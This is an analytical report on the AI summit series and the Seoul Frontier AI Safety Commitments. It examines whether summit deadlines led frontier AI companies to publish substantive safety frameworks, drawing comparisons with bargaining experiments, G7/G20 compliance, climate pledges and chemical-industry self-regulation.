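# AI Summit Deadlines and the Safety Commitments of Frontier AI Companies

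## The summits, the promises and the documents

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings about artificial intelligence. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and moves to Geneva in June 2027. Frontier AI companies (or frontier labs), which develop general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced level, also attend. Around the summits, these companies have signed pledges and published policies about the safety of their models. In the central pledge, made in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit.

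*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early achievements of the series, including that pledge, partly to its regular schedule. On this account, the companies delivered partly because they had a deadline. That may be right, but they may have had other reasons to write these documents, and a company can meet a deadline with a document that commits it to nothing. Whether the deadlines led companies to publish is therefore a separate question from whether the companies kept their promises.

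### From safety to action to impact

The British government called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and limited it to the dangers of the most advanced models. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and several companies published safety policies for the summit. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson report that the participants wanted a new summit every six months. Only Seoul came on that schedule. Paris followed after almost nine months and New Delhi after a year, and Geneva will follow after sixteen months, so a promise due "by the next summit" now has a long deadline.

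| Summit | Dates | Official title | Uses of "AI safety" in the declaration | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul (with the UK as co-host) | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
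| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | | |

The counts of the phrase come from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), who describe the summit series as a move "from safety to action to impact" in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The Korean hosts first broadened the agenda by adding innovation and inclusivity. Before the summit in France, officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. At New Delhi, the governments spoke of "secure and trusted AI" and focused on expanding the technology's use in poorer countries. Thirteen developers signed a new pledge there on usage data and under-represented languages.

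The agenda clearly moved away from safety, though counting a phrase is a crude way to measure this. Some of the fall from fifteen to zero is a change of vocabulary, and India did convene a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI". The shift had a practical effect on the Seoul pledge, because the companies made it at a summit about safety and it fell due at one about something else. Geneva may bring a partial return to safety. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and includes safe use in one of the summit's two priorities.

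### Frameworks, model cards and pledges

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes it alone and chooses when to publish it, unless it has promised a date. Companies give these frameworks different names. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, among others.

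Most frameworks rest on if-then promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of the Bletchley meeting, gives a typical example, in which a developer promises to add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The "if" is a threshold, a level of capability or risk that a company says will trigger safeguards or a halt. When the "then" is to stop developing or releasing the model, the promise is a halt condition. Meta's framework has two of these. Meta says it will not release a model it rates as high risk and will stop developing one it rates as critical. Nvidia's highest risk score leads instead to a detailed assessment and a vote by a committee, which Nvidia suggests could be its own ethics committee,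 so a model with that score can still pass.

A model card is a document that a company publishes with a particular model, reporting what the model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. Longer ones are called system cards. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a short document with test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type. Its two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The company writes the card, as it does the framework, but each card is tied to the release of a model, so a missing card is easy to spot.

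A voluntary pledge is a single text with many signatories. A government usually announces it, often at an event arranged partly for that purpose, and no statute requires companies to keep it. A company that signs the pledge promises to write a framework. In the framework it promises to run tests, and in the model card it reports the results. A company can fail at any of these steps, so one that published its framework on time may still have skipped the tests.

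### What the companies agreed to at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. These are the companies' own promises, separate from the Seoul Declaration that governments agreed the same day. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered clauses grouped under three intended outcomes.

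Clause I commits signatories to assessing the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life. They must do this before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. Considering results from outside evaluators is also required only "as appropriate".

Under clause II, the companies will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They will monitor how close each model comes to those thresholds, explain how they chose them and give specific examples of an intolerable situation. They should also take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. The governments had no thresholds of their own to offer, so each company set its own. The law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that ministers at Seoul aimed only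 to develop shared thresholds before the meeting in France.

Under Clause III, signatories will explain how they will choose and put in place mitigations, the measures that keep a risk below its threshold. These include security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

Clause IV contains the halt condition. Signatories commit to describe what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of the commercial pressure to deploy. The wording supports this description, but in practice the commitment's strength depends on clause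 II, because a company that sets its threshold high enough, or rates its own safeguards highly enough, will never have to halt. The drafters seem to have seen the problem, since they added at the end that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not specify who should be able to make that assessment.

In clause V the companies promise to keep investing in all of this and to take account of emerging standards. Clause VI, under the heading of accountability, covers only internal measures: governance structures, assigned roles and sufficient resources.

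The last two clauses cover transparency. Clause VII commits companies to report publicly on how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides for itself whether these exceptions apply, though it should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as its home government. Clause VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by stating that outsiders take no part.

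The numbered clauses are preceded by a list of current best practices that the signatories say they will follow. These include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations, which roughly means publishing model cards.

All the clauses apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a signatory whose models trail the most advanced ones would be exempt from most of the duties but would still need a framework.

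### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen companies to agree to the commitments. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

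Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added them to its web page that day, the Friday before the Paris summit opened on Monday. Read literally, their promise gave them three days to meet the deadline. Anyone counting the companies that met it has to decide whether to include these four, and so whether the total is sixteen or twenty.

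### The date, the room to change and the missing inspector

The companies promised their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", so the deadline would move if the summit did. After Bletchley, the summit was expected in the autumn of 2024, according to Michael Frank in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, but by the time of Seoul it had moved to early 2025. The deadline applies only to publishing a framework, not to the duties to assess, mitigate and halt, which have no date.

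A forcing function is a fixed event or date that makes people finish something they would otherwise postpone or not do. The term comes from design and safety engineering, where it means a constraint that physically prevents a mistake, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Business writers have borrowed it for deadlines. The Personal MBA, a management handbook, recommends artificial time limits for decisions under uncertainty, where people can always put off a hard choice by asking for more information. Setting risk thresholds for AI is that kind of decision. But a summit deadline is far weaker than the oven switch, because a company that misses it can go on building and selling models and faces at most embarrassment.

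Under the text, signatories' ways of meeting the commitments "may evolve", provided that they publish updates with their reasons. There is a decent case for this flexibility, because nobody in 2024 knew how best to test for these risks, and a rule that fixed that year's methods would have become outdated. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the flexibility at the time, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. But a company may also weaken its framework as freely as it strengthens it, as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

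The text names no body to inspect the frameworks and sets no penalty for failing to write one. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Paris summit was the natural time for a check, but Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet point out in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the organisers left any follow-up with the companies out of the programme. Outsiders did the checking instead. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites a tracker run by civil society. A year after Paris, Bengio and colleagues still found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

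Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that survey, welcomed the pledge but said in the government's announcement that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI also welcomed it, and expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On this view, companies would keep the pledge to protect their reputations until regulation is in place. That can work only if the promises are specific enough to check and someone compares them with what the companies do.

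### Telling a real promise from an empty one

A substantive commitment states an action and what triggers it, can be checked by outsiders, and requires more than the company was already doing. For example, a company that has never used outside testers might write, "If a model scores above 50 per cent on our published biology test, an independent laboratory will repeat the test, and we will post its report two weeks before release." Anyone could look for the report and compare its date with the release date.

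A commitment is cosmetic if it changes nothing the company does, or if no one could show that the company had broken it. An invented example is "We will continue to take appropriate steps to address serious risks." The word "continue" means the company need not change anything, and "appropriate" leaves it as the sole judge of its own performance.

Many real promises fall in between, and some are substantive for one signatory but cosmetic for another. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, traces the Seoul commitments to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The government's announcement asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". The promise therefore added little for those three, but it meant that Samsung and Naver had to write new frameworks.

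What became of a promise is a further matter, and six codes cover the possibilities.

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | The company did what it promised by the due date |
| Kept late | The company did it after the due date |
| Revised with reasons | The company changed the promise, said so publicly and explained why |
| Quietly removed | The company dropped or weakened the promise without a public notice that says so and gives reasons |
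| Never begun | The company took no visible step towards it |
| Impossible to check | Nobody outside the company could tell whether it kept the promise |

Each code applies to one promise by one company, and it can change. For example, a company may publish on time and quietly remove a clause a year later. "Revised with reasons" means only that the company was open about the change, which may still have removed most of the promise's substance. For a promise with no due date, "kept on time" means that the company was keeping it when somebody checked.

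If a promise is impossible to check, that should count against it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve frameworks and criticizes commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether companies have kept them. Leaving such promises out of the count would give the cleanest records to the companies that wrote the vaguest ones.

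Some companies are hard to code. IBM responded to the Seoul pledge with a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists neither among the published frameworks. The companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks", so METR's strict reading fits the pledge better than a generous one would. But the code "never begun" is not quite right for a company that published something.

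## What deadlines do in bargaining, diplomacy and corporate pledges

A deadline with no penalty, like the one in the Seoul pledge, can still get a company to publish a safety framework, most obviously because the company would look bad without one when its rivals have theirs. In a chapter published by the US National Academies, Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Frontier AI companies, some of whose own leaders have warned of catastrophe, plausibly belong in that group. A due date also lets outsiders know when to check. Before the Paris summit, a company without a framework could say that it was still writing one, but after the summit it had missed the deadline.

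This only works if somebody keeps the list. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, gives a company 24 months from its pledge to set a target. According to SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023), the organisation used to remove companies that missed the date from its public dashboard, which then showed neither the pledge nor the failure. It now leaves them there and marks them "Commitment Removed".

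A shared date also lets rivals move together. A company that publishes a halt condition on its own gives customers and investors a reason to prefer a competitor that has made no such promise. If all the competitors publish in the same month, no company faces that disadvantage alone. Inside each company, people who already wanted a safety policy have to compete for the attention of lawyers and executives who are busy with the next product. They can cite a date that the company has publicly accepted. This is plausible, though outsiders can rarely observe it.

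The host government also needs something to announce. The G7 Research Group's *Background on Compliance Assessments* describes leaders who have two or three days to reach an agreement while thousands of journalists wait outside. To avoid leaving the outcome to chance, officials seek promises beforehand, and companies are convenient to ask because they can make promises without consulting a legislature.

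All these pressures can also produce a text with little substance, even when everyone acts in good faith. Anyone can see on the due date whether a company has published, but judging what it published takes expertise and time, so the company gets much of the credit just for publishing on time. A host that wants a long list of signatories has a reason to soften the wording until the most reluctant company will sign. Rivals who publish together can copy each other's caution. The clauses that take longest to settle, such as those on where to set a threshold and when to halt, are the easiest to leave vague when time runs short.

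### Last-minute agreement in the laboratory

The classic evidence that deadlines affect agreement comes from *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker. Pairs of anonymous players exchanged offers by computer about how to divide lottery tickets for a cash prize. If they had not agreed when time ran out, neither player got any tickets. They had several minutes, far more than they needed, yet a large share of the pairs who agreed did so in the final seconds. Changing the conditions of the game affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

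A player who holds out early risks almost nothing and might win a better offer, but one who holds out in the last seconds could lose the whole prize. Agreements therefore cluster at the end, but this does not show that the deadline produced them. Some pairs would have agreed anyway and used the clock only to decide how long to hold out.

Other experiments suggest that time pressure does make people concede. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found more concessions and more agreements under high time pressure than under low. Time pressure affected negotiators' strategies more in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and less against a tough, inflexible opponent. Deciding when to stop developing a valuable product is very complex, so time pressure may affect strategies less in that case.

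A more basic difference from the AI industry is that players in the experiments needed each other's consent and lost the prize if they ran out of time. Neither condition applies to a company writing its own framework. The experiments more closely resemble the drafting of the Seoul text, which officials and companies had to finish before the summit, or an argument inside a company between its safety staff and its product managers.

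### Promises made at G7 and G20 summits

Governments have made promises at summits for decades, and researchers at the University of Toronto track whether they keep them. After each G7 or G20 summit, the researchers select priority promises and give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. They then convert the average into a percentage, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. A group of governments that had started work on every promise but completed none would therefore score 50 per cent.

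The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Petrina van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) has the latest scores. G7 members scored 80 per cent on 20 of the 148 promises they made in Canada in 2025, down from 92 per cent for the 2024 summit and 96 per cent for 2023. Using a stricter count, *AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) finds that members fully met 62 per cent of G7 commitments and 54 per cent of G20 commitments.

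The scores also depend heavily on what the leaders promised. At Kananaskis every member got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", a promise that would be hard to break. The lowest score, 31 per cent, was for a promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria that a market would have to meet, and no member fully complied. This is the promise most like the Seoul pledge, though the G7 had to write its roadmap jointly, while each AI company could write its framework alone.

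The Toronto researchers have reached conflicting findings on whether deadlines help leaders keep their promises. *Making G8 leaders deliver* (Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland, 2007) examined 30 health promises that G8 leaders made between 1996 and 2005. Promises with a timetable of one year or less scored 0.65 points higher on the scale from −1 to +1, and the paper recommended that leaders set one-year deadlines. However, only four of the promises had such a timetable, and two of those concerned the same fund for fighting AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

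Studies with far more data found the opposite. Kirton and Rapson (2020), in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, analysed 5,407 assessments of 277 G20 promises and found that compliance was about 15 per cent lower when the promise named a specific date. Using 7,940 assessments, Rapson and Kirton later estimated that compliance was 40 per cent lower for promises that mention a date and 37 per cent lower for those with a multi-year timeframe. These are presumably changes in odds. If so, a promise that members would otherwise keep 54 per cent of the time falls to about 41 per cent when it carries a date.

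The low compliance scores of promises with deadlines do not show that deadlines make governments break their word. Kirton and Rapson's explanation is that a date makes a promise harder to keep, because a government can be caught missing a date but can always claim to be supporting biological diversity. A low score may therefore mark a more substantive promise. Leaders may also attach dates to the harder jobs. The length of the deadline could matter too, since the researchers score compliance over roughly the year between summits, and a one-year promise falls due within that period. The Seoul deadline was similarly short, at under nine months. Both of the larger studies explain only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in compliance, and the researchers still see value in deadlines. In *G7 France*, the group's book for the 2026 summit, Ella Kokotsis advises leaders to make "ambitious commitments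 with clear deadlines" on energy.

Other features of a promise are more consistently linked to compliance. In the 2020 study, G20 compliance was about 12 per cent higher when leaders used strongly binding words such as "pledge", and about 4 per cent higher when ministers met on the same subject. Both effects could be causal, according to the study, though it advises caution. The result for ministers fits the idea that a summit helps people already working on a problem by giving them a place to exchange information and plan.

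AI companies should be more punctual than governments, because a chief executive can order a document and publish it, while a prime minister may need a parliament's vote to keep a promise. But an AI company that halts a model might lose its position to a rival within six months, which rarely happens to a G20 country that keeps an awkward promise. A good record on publishing would therefore be weak evidence that companies will honour their halt conditions.

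### The climate plans due in February 2025

The Paris Agreement on climate change requires countries to submit a new national plan every five years, each more ambitious than the last. The plans for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, by coincidence the day the AI summit opened in Paris. Carbon Brief's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025) counted 13 of 195 parties that met the deadline. IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* (2025), published slightly later, counted two more. Only the United States and Britain were on time among the G7 countries.

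UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), from the UN's climate secretariat, covers the 64 new plans submitted between January 2024 and the end of September 2025, by countries that produce about 30 per cent of global emissions. By 9 November, the day before the annual UN climate summit opened in Brazil, WRI (2025), an environmental research institute, counted 108 countries with new plans, representing 71 per cent of emissions. The European Union's single plan accounts for 28 of those entries, so the number of separate plans was nearer 80. Even so, many governments that had missed the formal deadline submitted plans in the last weeks before a meeting where everyone would notice if they hadn't. They had also had nine more months to write them, but the pattern suggests that an audience matters more than a date alone.

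The Seoul pledge made the next summit the deadline. Judging by the climate evidence, a much larger share of companies should have met it than the 13 of 195 countries that met their climate deadline, but the organisers of the Paris summit weakened the effect by leaving the companies' follow-up off the programme.

Plans submitted on time were not always good. The Biden administration met the deadline for the American plan, but President Trump then began withdrawing the country from the agreement. Of six punctual countries that the Climate Action Tracker follows, only Britain proposed domestic action consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, according to Climate Analytics' *The climate is warming and sea levels rising way faster than governments* (2025). More encouragingly, the UN report found that 89 per cent of the parties set targets for their whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their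 previous plans. A cycle that requires each plan to go beyond the last may well improve the texts over time. The Seoul pledge has no such cycle, only a promise to publish updates.

The comparison with AI fails on the number of parties and the pace of change. A government that misses a deadline along with 181 others attracts little attention, whereas one absentee among sixteen companies is easy to spot. A climate plan that arrives nine months late can still guide policy for most of a decade, but an AI company may release several models in that time, so a late framework can miss systems it should have covered.

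### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The best-known test of a corporate pledge without penalties concerns chemicals. The American trade association for chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and the public turned against the whole industry. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes specified procedures, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution. Companies assessed themselves once a year and could, in the association's words, "move at the pace that's right for them". The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

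*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether companies that joined the programme became cleaner. It used data on 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, available because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and worked out how much each facility would normally emit given its size and line of business. They then compared member companies with non-members.

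Members were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which in effect tests whether companies changed after joining or leaving. A cautious reading is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. King and Lenox do not press the stronger claim that it slowed them down. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their previous pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

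King and Lenox describe the danger as a "smoke screen". When every company has signed the same code, outsiders lose one way to tell careful companies from careless ones, and a careless company can use its membership as a defence after an accident. The Seoul pledge carries a similar risk, since its signatories include companies with years of safety work and companies with very little.

The industry replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. According to King, successful schemes usually have an outside threat to discipline members and an impartial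 check on whether they comply.

King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the American nuclear power industry's self-regulation highly successful. He attributed this partly to the small number of companies, their limited competition, and a government regulator that could act on what the industry's own inspectors found. Frontier AI companies are also few, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another. But they compete fiercely, and in most places no regulator has comparable powers to back up their pledges. AI also lacks anything like the public register of toxic releases that King and Lenox used. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, because there is no agreed measure of danger and much of the testing happens in private.

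### Policies that leave practice alone

Sociologists call this kind of gap decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, which earns the organisations legitimacy, but then keep those structures from changing their everyday work.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell widened the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Their paper led to a distinction between two kinds of decoupling, which Haack and Schoeneborn discuss in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy says. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy but does not achieve the policy's purpose. An AI company shows the first kind if it promises to test its models for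 help with biological weapons and then skips the tests. It shows the second if it runs every test on schedule but the tests cannot detect the danger, and an auditor with a checklist would still pass it.

Neither kind proves that anyone meant to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a company did not coordinate its response centrally, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. The same could happen at an AI company if its policy team published thresholds that the engineers had no way to measure. Rapid development makes the problem worse, because a framework that accurately describes a company's practice in February can be out of date by the summer once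 the models have changed, even if nobody decided to ignore it.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

There are three hypotheses about the AI summits. They may have caused companies to make substantive commitments they would not otherwise have made. They may have caused cosmetic commitments. Or companies may already have been preparing the documents, in which case the summits only set the date. Publication dates alone cannot show which hypothesis is right, because a cluster of frameworks around a summit is consistent with all three.

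*Political rationale, aims, and outcomes of health-related high-level meetings and special sessions*, a study of United Nations summits on health, found that any progress often came before the meeting, as momentum built. A before-and-after comparison that starts on the day of the summit would miss this progress, and one that starts earlier might count work that countries would have done anyway as an effect of the summit. After the meetings, most countries missed the targets. By 2020, four years after the meeting on drug-resistant infections, only 27 of 136 countries had implemented their national plans.

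| What to look at | If the summit caused substantive commitments | If it caused cosmetic ones | If it only set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with no earlier policy | They publish specific triggers and actions | They publish a description of what they already do | Few publish, unless a draft was under way |
| Similar companies that did not sign | They publish less, and their promises are weaker | They publish less but behave much the same | They publish at about the same rate, with similar content |
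| Conduct after publication | New tests, safeguards or delays follow from the text | Nothing changes | Any changes began before the pledge |
| Pledges without a due date | Companies do less of what they promised | Fewer documents appear, with little effect on conduct | Documents still appear, but at scattered times |
| The text a year or two later | The company keeps it, or revises it with reasons | The company neglects it or quietly removes the awkward parts | The company revises it when its products or plans require |

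None of these observations is decisive alone. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is especially likely to mislead, because companies that already planned to publish had the least to lose by signing. Later changes to a text are ambiguous too, since a company may weaken a promise it sincerely meant after learning how hard it is to keep. And the claim that a deadline "only set the date" is about what caused a document, which could be good or bad either way.

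The summit's effect may also differ by company. Three companies already had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge could at most have led them to revise those frameworks or to revise them sooner. Having a framework sooner still matters if a dangerous model arrives before the framework would otherwise have been ready. A newcomer such as Naver is a better test of whether the summit caused anything, and whether the result was substantive is better judged by what such a company did when it next released a model.

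## When the companies published

Twelve companies have published a safety framework, and six of them first did so in the thirty days before a summit, far more than would be expected by chance. But five of those six published in a single week in February 2025, when the promise made at the Seoul summit fell due, and later updates to the frameworks do not cluster around summits.

The table lists each company's first framework and main updates, and shows how far each was from the opening day of the nearest summit. The dates come from the documents and METR's index. For the newest versions, they come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, grades nine AI companies. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* includes a March 2026 copy of METR's index with the exact days for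 Meta and Microsoft.

| Date | Company | Document | First or update | Days from nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | First | 43 before Bletchley |
| 27 October 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Answers to the British government | Not frameworks | 5 before Bletchley |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | First | 47 after Bletchley |
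| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | First | 4 before Seoul |
| Summer 2024 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | First | About 1–3 months after Seoul |
| Summer 2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework | First | About 1–3 months after Seoul |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Version 2.0 | Update | 118 before Paris |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework | First | 7 before Paris |
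| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 | Update | 6 before Paris |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | First | 4 before Paris |
| 6–8 February 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | First | 2–4 before Paris |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | First | 2 before Paris |
| 9–10 February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | First | 0–1 before Paris |
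| By 20 February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | First | At most 10 after Paris |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | First | At most 7 weeks after Paris |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.1 | Update | 49 after Paris |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Version 2 | Update | 64 after Paris |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.2 | Update | 93 after Paris |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta | Version 1.1 | Update | 154 after Paris |
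| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Final version | Update | 180 before New Delhi |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 | Update | 147 before New Delhi |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 | Update | 8 after New Delhi |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Update | 51 after New Delhi |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 | Update | 60 after New Delhi |
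| April–May 2026 | Anthropic | Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | Updates | 44–104 after New Delhi |

A few of the February 2025 dates are inferences. The URL of G42's file contains an upload date of 6 February. Amazon's file name includes "2-7" and "2-9", presumably the dates of two late drafts. METR seems to list companies in order of publication, which would place Cohere between G42 and Microsoft. METR's link to xAI's draft leads to a file with 20 February in its name, but that file may have replaced an earlier copy.

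### Before there was a deadline

The British government got its first documents by writing to the leading companies in September 2023. The letters, from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked about nine areas, including the security of model weights, labels for AI-generated material and "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for the approach that safety frameworks take. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies published their replies on 27 October, the Friday before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to a seventh, from Inflection.

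These replies were answers to a questionnaire, and most of the companies had no framework to describe, but they show how a summit can determine when a document is published. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* repeats answers the company had already sent in a letter of 5 October. Anthropic wrote the letter at the government's request, and the timing of the summit determined when the public saw it, three weeks later.

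Anthropic's framework was already out by then, and in this case the company influenced the summit. METR had proposed the idea of such policies earlier in 2023, Anthropic adopted it in September, and the British government recommended it to the other companies in October.

OpenAI said just before the Bletchley summit that it was working on a policy of this kind, but it published the beta version seven weeks after the summit. OpenAI evidently saw the summit as a good occasion to announce the work, but not as a strong enough reason to finish it in time. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the companies announced the pledge at the Seoul summit. Google presumably knew what it was about to sign, and arriving with a framework already written would make it look like a leader.

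### The week before Paris

Companies had 265 days between the Seoul pledge and the opening of the Paris summit. Meta published its safety framework on day 258, and G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed within the week. Google DeepMind released the second version of its framework on day 259. This timing looks a lot like the bargaining experiments, in which players with plenty of time settled in the last few seconds.

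The companies had started writing the documents well before that week, though. The University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024) describes a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, led by Britain's AI Safety Institute, at which major developers presented the frameworks they were working on. Presenting to experts three months before the deadline may have improved the drafts as much as the deadline itself did, but outsiders can't tell, because the companies published nothing at the time.

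When the company frameworks came due, hardly anyone at the Paris summit paid attention to them. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, recounts that participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on the frameworks in hotels around the city. Inside the venue, the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits he was wrong to expect that the organisers would respect the process begun at Bletchley even if their priorities had changed.

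No official body checked the frameworks, though a few people raised them on or near the main stage. In *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, Hersey (2025) quotes Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface, who had read the new documents and found too many phrases like "we may decide". She wanted the commitments put into law.

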